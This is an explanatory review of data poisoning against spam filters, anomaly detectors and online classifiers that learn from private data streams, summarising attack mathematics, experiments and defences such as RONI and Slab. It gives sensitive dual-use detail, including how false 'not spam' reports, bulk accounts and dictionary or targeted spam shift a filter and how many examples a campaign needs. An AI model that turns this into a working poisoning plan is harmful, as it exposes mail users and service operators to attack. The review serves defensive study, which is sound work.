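# How feasible is it to poison a model trained on a continuous stream of private data?

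## How a model learns from a private stream, and what an attacker would need

Data poisoning means putting malicious examples or labels into the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. In most early research, the attacker tampers with a fixed dataset before training starts.

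Spam filters, malware detectors and fraud models mostly learn from a data stream, meaning training data that keeps arriving while the model is in use. Their operators retrain them repeatedly because spammers and fraudsters keep changing tactics. *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, a 2018 post about Google's defences, reports that 97% of the malicious attachments Gmail blocked on a given day differed from those it had blocked the day before. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes around 30 models running in parallel behind the company's antivirus, most of them updated daily.

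The operator usually keeps this training data private, so outsiders can neither read it nor edit it, which is a strong defence against direct tampering. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, grant that an attacker may find it hard to modify data saved on a company's internal server, but add that an attacker can poison the stream from outside when users supply the data. Feasibility depends on this outside route. The operator has to leave it open, even to people it cannot vet, because it needs strangers' mail and users' corrections to keep the filter current.

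### From inbox to deployed filter

When a stranger emails someone whose mail server runs a learned spam filter, the current filter scores the message and sends it to the inbox or the junk folder, and the server stores it. The filter has not yet learned from the message, because nobody has labeled it.

Large operators publish little about what happens next. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) confirms that Gmail's filters learn from users who mark mail as spam or as wanted, but gives no quantities. The documentation for Stalwart, a smaller mail server, describes its filter down to the default settings, so Stalwart is a better case to study. According to Stalwart's *Training*, a user who moves a message into the junk folder creates a spam example, and a user who moves one out creates a legitimate example. Deleting a message creates neither. A feedback signal is a user action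 that the operator turns into a label or reward. A user can also upload a message that nobody sent into a mailbox, with a "junk" or "not junk" flag already on it, and the server treats that as a labelled example too. An attacker with an account can therefore write both the example and its label.

Some labels don't come from users. According to Stalwart's *Automatic learning*, the server learns from a message as spam if it arrives at a spam trap (an address that exists only to catch spammers) and the filter already classes it as spam, or if at least two independent blocklists have flagged it. It learns from a message as legitimate if the sender is in the recipient's address book or if the message is a reply in a conversation where the recipient has written. These rules prevent a stranger from getting bad mail labelled as legitimate, but somebody who owns the receiving account can add any sender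 to its address book.

The next step is sampling. People report spam but rarely report legitimate mail, so a model trained only on new reports would drift towards classifying everything as spam. Stalwart corrects for this by keeping a reservoir of recent examples of each kind and reusing those of the scarcer kind. This helps honest users, but a false "not spam" report also joins the scarcer kind, where there are few genuine reports to dilute its effect and it may be used in more than one training run.

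Stalwart trains its model every 12 hours by default, provided the server holds at least 100 examples of each kind, and the server keeps examples for 180 days. All users train some of the model's weights together, while other weights belong to one account. The shared weights make poisoning worthwhile, because if every account had its own separate filter, an attacker who filed false reports would spoil only his own mail.

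A careful operator tests a new model before releasing it. Drawing on Google's experience, Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends running the new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic, without using its output, and checking how much the results differ. He also recommends a "golden" set of hand-picked attacks and normal content that a model must classify correctly before launch. It is unclear how many teams run these tests. Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, examined 3,000 production pipelines at Google and found steps that validate the data or the model in about half of them. Only one trained model in four or five reached deployment, but consecutive training runs shared about two thirds of their data on average (partly because teams train several models side by side on the same inputs). A poisoned batch that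 misses one release can therefore easily be in the data for the next.

If the model passes, it replaces the old filter and starts sorting new mail, and users then correct its mistakes. The update cycle is the time from collecting a batch of data to deploying the model trained on it. The old model stays in use until then.

### Three ways of updating

Some models update after every example. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, study the standard version, online gradient descent, in which each arriving example nudges the model's weights:

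new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the error on this example + gradient of a penalty term)

The gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and the learning rate η, which typically shrinks over time, sets the size of the step. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the order of the data matters, and the same malicious example can do more harm at one position in the stream than at another. There is also no natural pause for a release test.

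More often the operator freezes the model between retrains. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, calls retraining on a fixed schedule the de facto industrial standard. What goes into each retrain varies, and Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, separate two practices. Full-history retraining uses all the data collected so far. Sliding-window retraining uses only the newest data and discards the rest. How far back the data reaches is the memory window. A current example comes from Meta, where Askari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Launch*, describe a model that the company retrains every night on the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 of them, holding out the newest day as a test. (The model predicts how fast computing jobs will run, so nobody has an obvious motive to poison it, but the schedule is typical of what a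 security team might use.)

These choices affect how quickly a malicious example influences the model and how long that influence lasts. Under full-history retraining, the example stays in the data permanently but counts for less as legitimate data accumulates. Under a sliding window, it keeps its weight until it ages out, and the attacker then has to send another. Per-example updating responds fastest. Dasari ran 3,933 simulations of models facing a change in the data and found that, with per-example updates, the retraining schedule made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. With frozen models, the schedule moved accuracy after the change by 15 to 55 percentage points. The simulations used a simple linear model, immediate correct labels and no attacker, but a model that adapts within minutes to correct labels will presumably adapt just as fast to poisoned ones.

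### What the attacker is after

An indiscriminate attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, for example, researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. If people lose enough legitimate mail this way, they stop using the filter. NIST notes, however, that operators can usually detect such attacks by watching standard measures of accuracy.

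A targeted attack changes the model's answer on particular inputs while hardly changing its overall accuracy. For example, it might let one spammer's campaign through or block a competitor's newsletter. This is almost trivial if the attacker controls the labels, since a few mislabeled examples of the chosen input will teach the model the wrong answer. Some spam groups have attempted roughly this on a large scale against Gmail by reporting their own spam as "not spam".

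A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a spammer might teach a filter that any message with a certain odd phrase in the footer is legitimate, then put the phrase in everything he sends. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. That requirement is a serious obstacle in some settings, but not in email, where the spammer writes the messages himself.

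The release tests described above are much better at detecting general degradation than targeted attacks or backdoors. A golden set will expose a filter that has become bad at everything, but it will miss a targeted attack unless it happens to include the targeted inputs, and a backdoor unless someone guesses the trigger.

### Ways in

An attacker has five broad routes to the training data.

- Sending items. Anybody can write to an email address or submit a file to a malware-scanning service. The sender chooses the content and someone else chooses the label, a situation researchers call clean-label poisoning. NIST gives the case of attackers who submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, where antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the label.
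- Giving feedback. An account holder can supply labels, usually through the same buttons as everyone else. Email is not special in this respect: Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a payment-fraud model that takes in feedback from merchants when payments are marked as fraudulent.
- Running many accounts. The usual answer to false feedback is a contribution cap, a limit on how much training data any one account, device or address can supply. The usual answer to a cap is more accounts. Bursztein reports that black-market forums routinely sell accounts and internet addresses, and he names the industry's own rate limits as a major reason the trade exists.
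- Controlling a device or a data supplier. In federated learning, users' devices compute model updates on their own data and send only the updates to a server. Someone who controls a device can send any update at all, including one that no real data would produce. A company that sells data or labels to the operator has comparable power over its own share.
- Breaking in or working inside. An intruder or a dishonest employee can edit stored examples, change labels or alter the training code.

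Privacy helps only against break-ins and insiders, and only while the access controls hold. It leaves the other four routes open because each uses a channel the operator set up on purpose. NIST recommends protecting training sets with access controls and records of where data came from. Both measures are sensible, but a false report from a valid account satisfies them.

Privacy does limit what an attacker knows. Researchers distinguish between white-box attackers, who know the training data and the model in full; black-box attackers, who know almost nothing and can at best submit inputs and see the results; and grey-box attackers in between, who might hold similar data or know what type of model the operator uses. Someone outside a private stream starts near the black-box end, but he can learn more by opening an account, emailing himself and seeing which folder the message lands in. Bursztein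 therefore advises operators to return as little information as possible and to delay it. Even with patient probing, though, an attacker will struggle to learn how many honest examples the operator holds, and the number of poisoned examples he needs depends on that.

### How many examples

Let B be the number of benign examples in the memory window and m the number of malicious ones. The poison share a is the malicious fraction of everything used in training, a = m/(m + B). Solving for m gives

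m = aB/(1 − a)

Suppose, for illustration, that a service trains on 10 million benign items a day with a 30-day window, so B is 300 million, and that an attack needs a poison share of 1%. The attacker needs 0.01 × 300 million / 0.99, or about 3.03 million malicious examples. If each account is capped at 10 examples for the whole window, that takes about 303,000 accounts. To hold the share at 1%, the attacker must add about 101,000 examples every day, because each day's batch drops out of the window 30 days later.

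The result depends heavily on how the operator builds the training set. Each row below changes one thing in the example but keeps the 1% share and the cap of 10 examples per account over the period in memory.

| Set-up | Benign examples | Malicious examples needed | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day window | 300 million | 3.03 million | 303,000 |
| 1-day window | 10 million | 101,000 | 10,100 |
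| Full history, three years | 10.95 billion | 111 million | 11.1 million |
| 30-day window, but only 1 honest item in 1,000 gets a label | 300,000 | 3,030 | 303 |

The last row, on user feedback, deserves the most attention. Honest users label a small part of their mail, while an attacker labels every item he cares about, so the model's protection depends on the number of honest labels rather than the volume of traffic. A service can handle billions of messages and still learn from a fairly small pool of "not spam" clicks. If the operator instead trained on a random thousandth of the stream, the attacker would gain nothing, because sampling would discard his examples at the same rate as everyone else's.

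The number of accounts needed also depends on whether the cap applies per window or per day. A cap of ten examples per account per day would let each account supply 300 over the 30 days, cutting the first row from 303,000 accounts to about 10,100. The 1% is an assumption, and it is an open question whether the share is the right measure or whether it should be the poison count, the absolute number of malicious examples.

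### Four separate questions

Feasibility covers four things: how much data the attack needs, what access the attacker needs, what he has to know, and how long the effect lasts. Studies tend to examine one of these while making assumptions about the others that favor the attacker. Wang and Chaudhuri study how much damage an attacker can do by altering a limited number of examples, but their attacker sees the entire stream in advance, in order, and can rewrite any example in it. Zhang and Zhu's main attacker is more realistic because he doesn't know future data, but he still knows the model and all past data and can alter each item as it arrives. Someone who can only send email lacks that knowledge, and he can add examples but not replace honest ones. If such a study finds that altering a few examples is enough, that is good evidence that the learning method is fragile, but weaker evidence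 that an outsider could exploit it.

Duration is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because an effect could outlast the data that caused it. With a 30-day window, the effect ends 30 days after the last malicious example if each retrain starts from scratch, but some retrains start from an old model's weights. About 9% of the training runs that Xin and colleagues studied belonged to pipelines that do this. Stalwart's scheduled runs also add new examples to the existing model. An administrator who discovers bad examples can delete them, but the model has already been trained on them, so the sure remedy is to reset it and retrain it on the remaining examples.

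## What mathematics says about moving a model that keeps updating

One of the simplest models that keep updating is an anomaly detector that compares each new item with the average of past ones. Security teams have used such detectors to spot malicious web requests. The detector represents each request as a list of numbers, or a point in space, and keeps a running mean of the points it has accepted. If a new point is within a distance r of the mean, the detector treats it as normal and includes it in the mean. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

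Suppose an attacker has an exploit that lies outside this ball. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how many acceptable points he must send to move the ball until it covers the exploit. He can add points but cannot change or delete the stored ones. His best strategy is to place each point exactly on the edge of the ball, on the line from the mean towards the exploit, because the detector rejects anything farther out and anything nearer moves the mean less. Each point shifts the mean a little, and the edge with it, so he places the next point on the new edge.

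If the detector keeps everything and starts with n benign points, the first malicious point is one of n + 1 and moves the mean by r/(n + 1), the second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i malicious points,

shift = r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≤ r ln(1 + i/n)

For large n the sum is very close to the logarithm, so a shift of D radii takes about n(e^D − 1) malicious points. This number grows exponentially with the distance because each point the attacker sends reduces the effect of later ones.

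If the detector has a fixed memory of n points, each new point replaces an old one, so the influence of a new point stops shrinking as data arrives. Every malicious point moves the mean by r/n, and a shift of D radii takes nD points. With n = 10,000, an attacker needs about 191,000 points to shift the mean by 3r if the detector keeps all its data, and 30,000 if its memory is fixed. A shift of 5r takes about 1.47 million points if the detector keeps all its data, and 50,000 if its memory is fixed.

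The r/n figure assumes that the detector gives all its old points slightly less weight at each step. A sliding window, which drops its oldest point instead, is weaker, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two as essentially equivalent. During the first 10,000 steps, each malicious point pushes out a benign one, so the shift is 1.72r instead of 1r. By the same arithmetic, the shift reaches 3r after about 16,700 points. Kloft and Laskov also tried a detector that discards the old point most similar to the new one, to preserve variety, and found that the attack still progressed linearly.

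An operator can't keep all past data, though, because a detector adapts more slowly to legitimate changes as its memory grows. The purpose of updating it is to follow those changes.

### Honest traffic sets a ceiling

So far the attacker has had the stream to himself. Now let a fraction v of the arriving points be his and the rest benign, and let the benign points average out at the original mean. A malicious point pushes the mean outwards by r/n. A benign one pulls it back by 1/n of the distance it has already moved. The expected change per arrival is therefore

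[v × r − (1 − v) × shift] / n

This falls to zero when the shift reaches rv/(1 − v), so the attack stalls. To achieve a shift of D radii, an attacker therefore needs a share v of at least D/(1 + D).

| Attacker's share of the stream | Largest shift he can hold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01r |
| 5% | 0.05r |
| 10% | 0.11r |
| 25% | 0.33r |
| 50% | 1r |
| 75% | 3r |

So the 30,000 points that were enough for a 3r shift achieve almost nothing if they make up 5% of the traffic. To reach 3r, the attacker would need three quarters of the stream, however long he waited. The memory n does not affect the maximum shift, only how fast he approaches it. With n = 10,000 and a 5% share, he is halfway there after about 7,300 arrivals. Keeping all the data does not change the maximum either, since new points from the attacker and from legitimate users lose influence at the same rate, but he approaches it more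 and more slowly.

The ceiling depends on the detector accepting every benign point however far the ball has moved, which is false for large shifts. At 3r, no benign point would be inside the ball. Well before then, the detector would start rejecting benign traffic, which would weaken the pull back and speed up the attack. Kloft and Laskov address this by having the operator stop the learning and restore a safe model if the false-alarm rate passes a limit. With a limit of 0.5% and an attacker share of 5%, the ceiling rises only from 0.053r to 0.058r. This fix works only if the operator has enough traffic known to be benign to measure false alarms reliably.

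They also assume that the attacker knows the mean at every moment, on the grounds that someone who can eavesdrop on the same traffic can compute nearly the same mean. This is plausible for an unencrypted web server in 2010 but much less so for a private mail stream. An attacker who has to guess where the edge is will waste some points outside it and place others too far inside, so he will need more points than these formulas suggest.

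Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of exploit against detectors trained on real web requests and found that they lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the ball, so an attacker needs to shift it only that far. At that distance, full and fixed memory differ little (if n is 10,000, a shift of 0.18r takes about 1,970 points with full memory and 1,800 with fixed memory). For one exploit, the formula gave a required share of 15.2% of the traffic, and in simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Across the exploits, the attacker needs between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, which is within reach on a quiet website. For the imaginary service in the previous section, with 300 million benign items in memory, even 5.5% means about 17.5 million malicious items.

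### Attacking a classifier step by step

Most of the models in question are classifiers, but the same idea carries over. The running mean follows the rule

new mean = old mean + η × (new point − old mean)

with η = 1/n for a fixed memory and a shrinking η for a full one. In online gradient descent, the learning rate η does a similar job. A constant rate gives the model a short memory, while a shrinking rate makes later examples count for less.

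Wang and Chaudhuri turned the attack on such a classifier into two formal problems. Take a stream of T examples, and let w₁, w₂, …, w_T be the weights after each step. The attacker may alter at most K of the examples, and each altered example has to stay inside a bounded region so that he cannot win with absurdly large values. Let f(w) measure how well a model with weights w serves him, for instance by its error rate. Then he solves one of these:

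- semi-online: maximise f(w_T), the damage to the final model
- fully online: maximise f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T), the damage summed over the whole stream

The semi-online version applies when an operator trains a model on a stream and then releases it, while the fully online version applies when the model is in use throughout its training.

Both problems are hard to solve exactly, because changing one example changes every later set of weights and there are far too many ways to choose K positions out of T to check them all. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore restricted the choice of positions. One of their attacks changes an unbroken run of examples. Another changes a block at the start to teach the model the wrong behavior, then changes one example at regular intervals to reinforce it.

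The experiments with these attacks used streams of 400 examples, including spam and images of digits. When the learning rate was constant or shrank slowly, an attacker targeting the final model did best by attacking at the end of the stream, because no clean data followed to undo the damage. An attacker trying to do damage throughout the stream mostly did better by starting early. The final model was generally the easier target. A rapidly shrinking learning rate made the classifier more vulnerable and moved the best place to attack to the start of the stream for both goals.

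For the running mean, by contrast, a shrinking rate was safer because the attack began later. Kloft and Laskov's detector has already collected n clean points when the first malicious one arrives, whereas Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker can alter the first examples, which carry the most weight. Keeping all past data protects a model against late attacks but also preserves any early poison, so a new service is most exposed in its first weeks.

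### What it costs not to know the future

An attacker who picks the best positions in a stream needs to have seen the whole stream, which nobody outside a laboratory has. Zhang and Zhu asked how much worse he does without that foresight. In their set-up, a fixed but unknown source produces one item at a time. The attacker sees the item and the current model, replaces the item with one of his own, and the model updates. At each step he pays

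λ × (distance between the model and his target) + (size of the change he made)

and he tries to keep the total low, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before (γ is slightly below 1).

The attacker cannot plan exactly, because he does not know which items will arrive next. But he can treat the items he has seen so far as a sample of what is coming, use it to plan a series of changes, make only the first change, and then plan again with one more item in the sample. Engineers control chemical plants and cars this way.

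The price of his ignorance depends on how far his estimate of the source is from the truth. If ε measures that gap and G is the highest cost he can incur in one step, Zhang and Zhu prove that ignorance adds at most

γGε / (1 − γ)²

to his total. When the source draws from a finite set of items, ε shrinks like 1/√n with n observations, so four times as much data halves the bound. The bound is loose, however. With γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, it comes to 9,900Gε, while the worst total he could possibly suffer is 100G. The formula tells him nothing until ε falls to about 0.01, which is a very accurate estimate.

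The experiments are more informative. In a small artificial problem, the attacker tried to push two cluster centres apart and was scored on the результат, with lower scores being better. Doing nothing scored 3,643. A clairvoyant attacker who knew the whole stream scored 1,256, and one who knew only the past scored 1,265, missing less than half a percent of the possible improvement. Zhang and Zhu then repeated the comparison on ten tasks built from real data, giving the attacker who couldn't see the future 1,000 earlier items to learn from. He matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven tasks where he had enough computing time to plan 80 steps ahead. He typically made large changes early to bring the model close to his target quickly, then small ones to keep it there.

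Hiding future data from an attacker therefore protects a model very little if that data resembles past data. The resemblance is somewhat weaker in a real security stream, because spammers and fraudsters keep changing tactics. But ordinary mail probably changes more slowly, and an attacker who wants to disguise himself as ordinary mail mainly needs to predict what ordinary mail will look like.

A private stream hides past data and the model as well as future data, but Zhang and Zhu's attacker sees the first two. One of their two methods works without knowing the update rule, but it still needs to see the model. Their results therefore measure only the effect of not knowing future data, which hinders an attacker less than not seeing past data or the model.

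### Filters, and why easy problems resist

These classifiers had little defense against poisoning. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studied four standard filters that discard suspicious examples before the model learns from them. The attacker inserts examples instead of rewriting honest ones, which is closer to what an outsider can do, and tries to move the model to specific weights.

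The weakest filter treats each example as a vector and accepts any whose length is below a limit. Gradient descent moves the weights along the direction of each example's vector, forwards or backwards depending on its label. The limit therefore makes the attacker's steps smaller but still lets him choose their direction. Wang and colleagues prove that he can get within a distance ε of his target with a number of examples proportional to log(1/ε), so getting ten times closer takes only a fixed number of extra examples. A tighter limit slows the attack but also rejects honest data.

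Another defence is to have someone other than the attacker supply the labels, as happens with files submitted to a malware-scanning service. The attacker then chooses the item but not the direction of the push. The attack is still as fast as before if the labeler gives small items that point the right way labels that help the attacker. But the model only adds up positive multiples of the pushes it accepts. The attack is therefore impossible, however many examples the attacker submits, if all the permitted pushes lie in a convex region (one without dents) that contains no point in the direction he needs. Between these extremes, the outcome varies case by case.

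The remaining two filters use the average of each class. One rejects examples that are too far from the average of their labeled class. The other, called Slab, measures that distance only along the line joining the two class averages. Both allow rapid poisoning when the threshold is loose, and both can keep the attacker from ever reaching the target when it is tight. Slab performed best in tests on four data sets, where its threshold could be tight enough for the theory to rule out the attack while still accepting 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

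However, Wang and colleagues compute the class averages from an initial set of clean data that the attacker cannot reach. If the operator never updates those averages, the filter will become outdated as honest data changes. If the operator does update them from the stream, they become running means, which an attacker can start by shifting.

Blocking one set of target weights is also different from keeping the error rate low while the model is in use. Wang and colleagues use two invented examples to show that keeping the error rate low depends heavily on how difficult the learning problem is. In both, the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and the operator uses only the weak length filter.

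In the easy problem, every input is either +1 or −1 and the label is its sign. The model has only one weight to learn, and each clean example contains all the information needed to learn it. The attacker can make the model wrong briefly, but clean data soon corrects it, and he cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples.

The hard problem has 10,000 weights, and each clean example carries information about only one of them, so a million clean examples include about 100 for each weight. A poisoned example can spread its length evenly over all 10,000 weights and push each one by up to 0.01. The attacker has 100,000 such examples. Together they can push each weight by up to 1,000, while the clean data can push it by at most 100. Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability above 99%, the attacker can make the model wrong on at least half of the million clean examples.

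The pattern was the same on real data when 10% of the stream was malicious. The attack did the least damage on a breast-cancer data set with nine features. It did the most on film reviews, which had 100 features and less distinct classes, and under the weaker filters it caused more errors there than there were poisoned examples. The damage was intermediate for images of digits and clothing, even though they had 784 features, probably because the images have very similar layouts. The best threshold usually kept 70% to 90% of the data.

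A text-based spam filter is probably towards the hard end, since it has thousands of word weights and each message involves only a few of them. That would help explain why stuffing spam with ordinary words worked so well in 2008. However, Wang and colleagues' results all concern simple linear classifiers with two classes, and they assume an attacker who fully knows the model and the filter.

### The point where accuracy collapses

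Even a successful attack may not show up gradually. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied an attacker who leaves the inputs alone and changes the labels. They use a "teacher" model to produce correct labels and a "student" model to learn from them, which makes it possible to calculate exactly where the student ends up. The attacker wants the student to copy a target of his own, and changing labels costs him something. Let C be the price of changing labels, so that 1/C is the strength of the attack. For a linear model that learns from large batches, the student settles at

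d = 1/(1 + C)

where d = 0 means that it has learned the correct model and d = 1 that it has learned the attacker's.

If the attacker's target is the exact opposite of the correct model, the student's weights are (1 − 2d) times the correct ones. At d = 0.4 they are a fifth of their correct size but still have the right sign, so the student classifies everything correctly. At d = 0.6 they have the wrong sign, and it gets everything wrong. Accuracy drops from 100% to zero at d = 0.5, which is where C = 1. Margiotta and colleagues saw a similar but somewhat more gradual collapse when they trained image classifiers on digits and on photographs of cats and dogs, including large networks in which only the last layer kept learning.

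Accuracy can look perfect in tests until shortly before the model fails. The model's scores shrink towards zero before then, so an operator who also monitors them would have some warning.

Smaller batches make the attack stronger when the attacker has to make the same change to every label in a batch. At C = 1, d is 0.5 for very large batches, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.75 when examples arrive one at a time. This is because he can only tailor the change to the average of a batch, but he can tailor it exactly when there is one example. If he can tailor the change to each label separately, d is 0.75 at any batch size.

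These figures assume that the attacker can reach every label. If he reaches only a fraction ρ of each large batch, the formula becomes d = 1/(1 + C/ρ), so with a tenth of the labels he needs ten times the strength to cause the collapse. Even this overstates his power, because the calculation lets him change a label by any amount. With a tenth of the labels, he would have to move each one five times the full distance from the correct value to his target, but a "not spam" button only lets him flip a label. If he is limited to flipping and treats all the labels he controls alike, he has to control more than half of all labels to reverse the model's answers. A minority of false reports may still change the answer on particular messages.

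Margiotta and colleagues also found that a greedy attacker, who looks only one step ahead, does almost as well as a clairvoyant one. Zhang and Zhu's greedy attacker did badly on their artificial problem, reducing his cost only from 3,643 to 3,372. The two results are compatible because Zhang and Zhu's attacker simply minimized the immediate cost, while Margiotta and colleagues first used past data to find the best weight for their attacker to put on the next step. A greedy attack can therefore work well if the attacker knows enough about the model to tune the attack. Margiotta and colleagues did not model any defences.

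### Why a lasting attack looks like real change

The discussion so far has assumed that the honest data stays the same, but operators retrain because it changes. A defence that rejects whatever looks new would defeat the purpose. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) ask when any guarantee is possible for a model that learns from successive batches of data. In their setting, operators fit the model to the newest batch at each update, using a penalty they choose to discourage it from moving away from its previous weights. Here, a guarantee means that the model's excess error falls to zero as the number of batches, T, grows.

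Hu and Duan sort attacks by three properties. An attack is frequent if it alters a fixed share of all batches, and infrequent if it alters only a fixed number, however long the stream runs. It is unbounded if the budget for changing each batch grows at least in proportion to T. It is shifted if the changes push the data in some direction on average, rather than adding noise that averages to zero.

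| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | None possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | None possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Error falls to zero |
| Frequent | Bounded | Not shifted | Error falls to zero |

The first row matters most for a private stream, and its proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the model has to learn a single number w*, and each batch contains one noisy measurement of it. Each update mixes the old estimate with the new measurement:

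new estimate = c × old estimate + (1 − c) × new measurement

The operator chooses c between 0 and 1 at each step, and a larger c means more caution. Let the attacker add the same amount Δ to every measurement. After T steps the average error is

Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T) × (starting error − Δ)

If the operator is so cautious that the product of the c's never shrinks to zero, the starting error never disappears, and the model fails to learn even when nobody attacks it. If the product does shrink to zero, the error tends to Δ. No choice of c avoids both outcomes. A measurement of w* with Δ added looks exactly like a measurement of a true value that has moved to w* + Δ, so a model that can follow a real change will also follow the poisoned measurements.

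A simpler way to defeat the model is to add large noise. Averaging T independent measurements divides the variance of the noise by at most T, so if the attacker's variance grows as fast as T, taking more measurements doesn't make the average more accurate.

Infrequent attacks are easier to handle because they stand out. Hu and Duan compare each update with the previous one in a way that cancels the influence of everything earlier, and discard both if the result is unusually large. For linear models with poisoned labels, if K of T batches are poisoned, the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T, so it shrinks toward zero as clean batches accumulate. Ten times as many poisoned batches make the bound a hundred times larger. For frequent, bounded noise, they choose a penalty that makes the model rely less on the features the attacker could exploit most, and they prove fast convergence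 in the special case where the data's structure stays the same.

They also tested the detector on 100 batches of images, ten of them poisoned. It caught all the attacks, while on one of the two data sets accuracy alone gave hardly any sign that something was wrong. But ten batches in 100 could equally be the start of a frequent attack, since the definitions only separate the two as the stream goes on for ever. An operator looking at last month's data cannot tell which row of the table applies. (Whether an attacker needs a fixed share or a fixed number of examples is a question with a theory of its own.)

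Hu and Duan's impossibility result also rests on one case, in which the attacker poisons every batch and every method of this type fails. One such case is enough to rule out a guarantee, but it does not show that someone who controls 5% of the data in each batch will succeed. In the one-number example, if the attacker could shift one twentieth of the measurements in each batch by Δ and the model took their average, the lasting error would be Δ/20. He could make Δ larger, but then his measurements would start to look odd beside the honest ones. An operator who has something the attacker can't easily forge, such as a reliable record of when each item arrived, may be able to prove a stronger guarantee.

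The theory covers models that keep updating their previous weights, as the Stalwart mail server's filter does, but not models that retrain on stored data. However, Hu and Duan included one method that mixes saved examples into each new batch. It resisted occasional attacks better than a standard penalty method did, because the saved examples were clean, but it did considerably worse than the penalty method when attacks were frequent.

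Their attacker knows the current state of the model and the whole of the current batch, which an attacker normally wouldn't know if the data and model were private. He needs this knowledge to aim his noise at the most sensitive features, so secrecy should weaken the attacks in the last row of the table. It does much less to prevent a lasting shift, because an attacker can add the same Δ every time without knowing anything about the model or anyone else's data. He only needs a way to get into batch after batch.

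## Experiments on classifiers fed by a stream

Anyone who can send email can repeatedly get messages into a spam filter's training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested what an attacker with little more than this access could do to SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads.

They imagined an organisation that trains one filter on all its users' mail and retrains it periodically, such as weekly. The attacker can put any text in the body of a message but has little control over the headers. The organisation always correctly labels his messages as spam in training, so he can't directly teach the filter to let spam through. But he can make it block so much legitimate mail that people turn it off and see his spam.

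SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, where a high score suggests spam, and combines up to 150 of the most informative scores into a verdict of "spam", "legitimate" or "unsure". Apart from a correction for words it has rarely seen, the score is

score of a word = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages containing the word and h is the share of legitimate messages containing it.

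A spam message that contains a whole dictionary raises the score s of every word in it. Suppose the filter has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones, which gives it a score of 0.09. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages containing the word, 1% of the new total, its score rises to 0.68. The score of a common word that appears in 1,000 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. The attack therefore works mainly through rare words, because the filter has little unpoisoned data about each of them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's invented problem with 10,000 weights was easy to poison for the same reason.

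Nelson and colleagues took their training messages from a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on mail from the energy company Enron. They added 101 attack messages, each containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, to a training set of 10,000. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, and they judged most users would gain nothing from continuing to use it. Attack messages built from an English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because they lacked the slang and misspellings found in real mail.

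The poison made up 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the words. According to Nelson and colleagues, 204 of the Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. At that average length, the 101 messages supplied roughly three quarters of all the words the filter learned from. An operator could make the attack much harder by limiting how much text the filter learns from any one message. The experiment added all the poison at once and trained the filter once, so it didn't test how the damage would develop over weeks of retraining.

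### Guessing the words of one email

An attacker who wants to block one particular email can send much shorter messages. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. He sends the customer spam that contains the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. When the filter trains on this spam, it learns to associate those words with spam.

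To test this, they chose 20 legitimate emails as targets, started from 5,000 clean messages, and varied how much of each target the attacker could guess. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages, an attacker who guessed half the words succeeded 32% of the time. (The paper describes 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.)

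An attacker can guess many of the target's words wrong and still succeed, because the words in the attack messages become much more suspicious, while the other words in the target become only slightly less so. Bids are also easy to guess because they often follow a template.

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspicious one, and compares the two versions on 50 other messages, repeating this five times with different samples. Each dictionary message made the filter correctly classify at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 fewer for ordinary spam. RONI therefore caught every dictionary message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against messages aimed at a single email because that email hasn't arrived yet, so the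 test can't include it.

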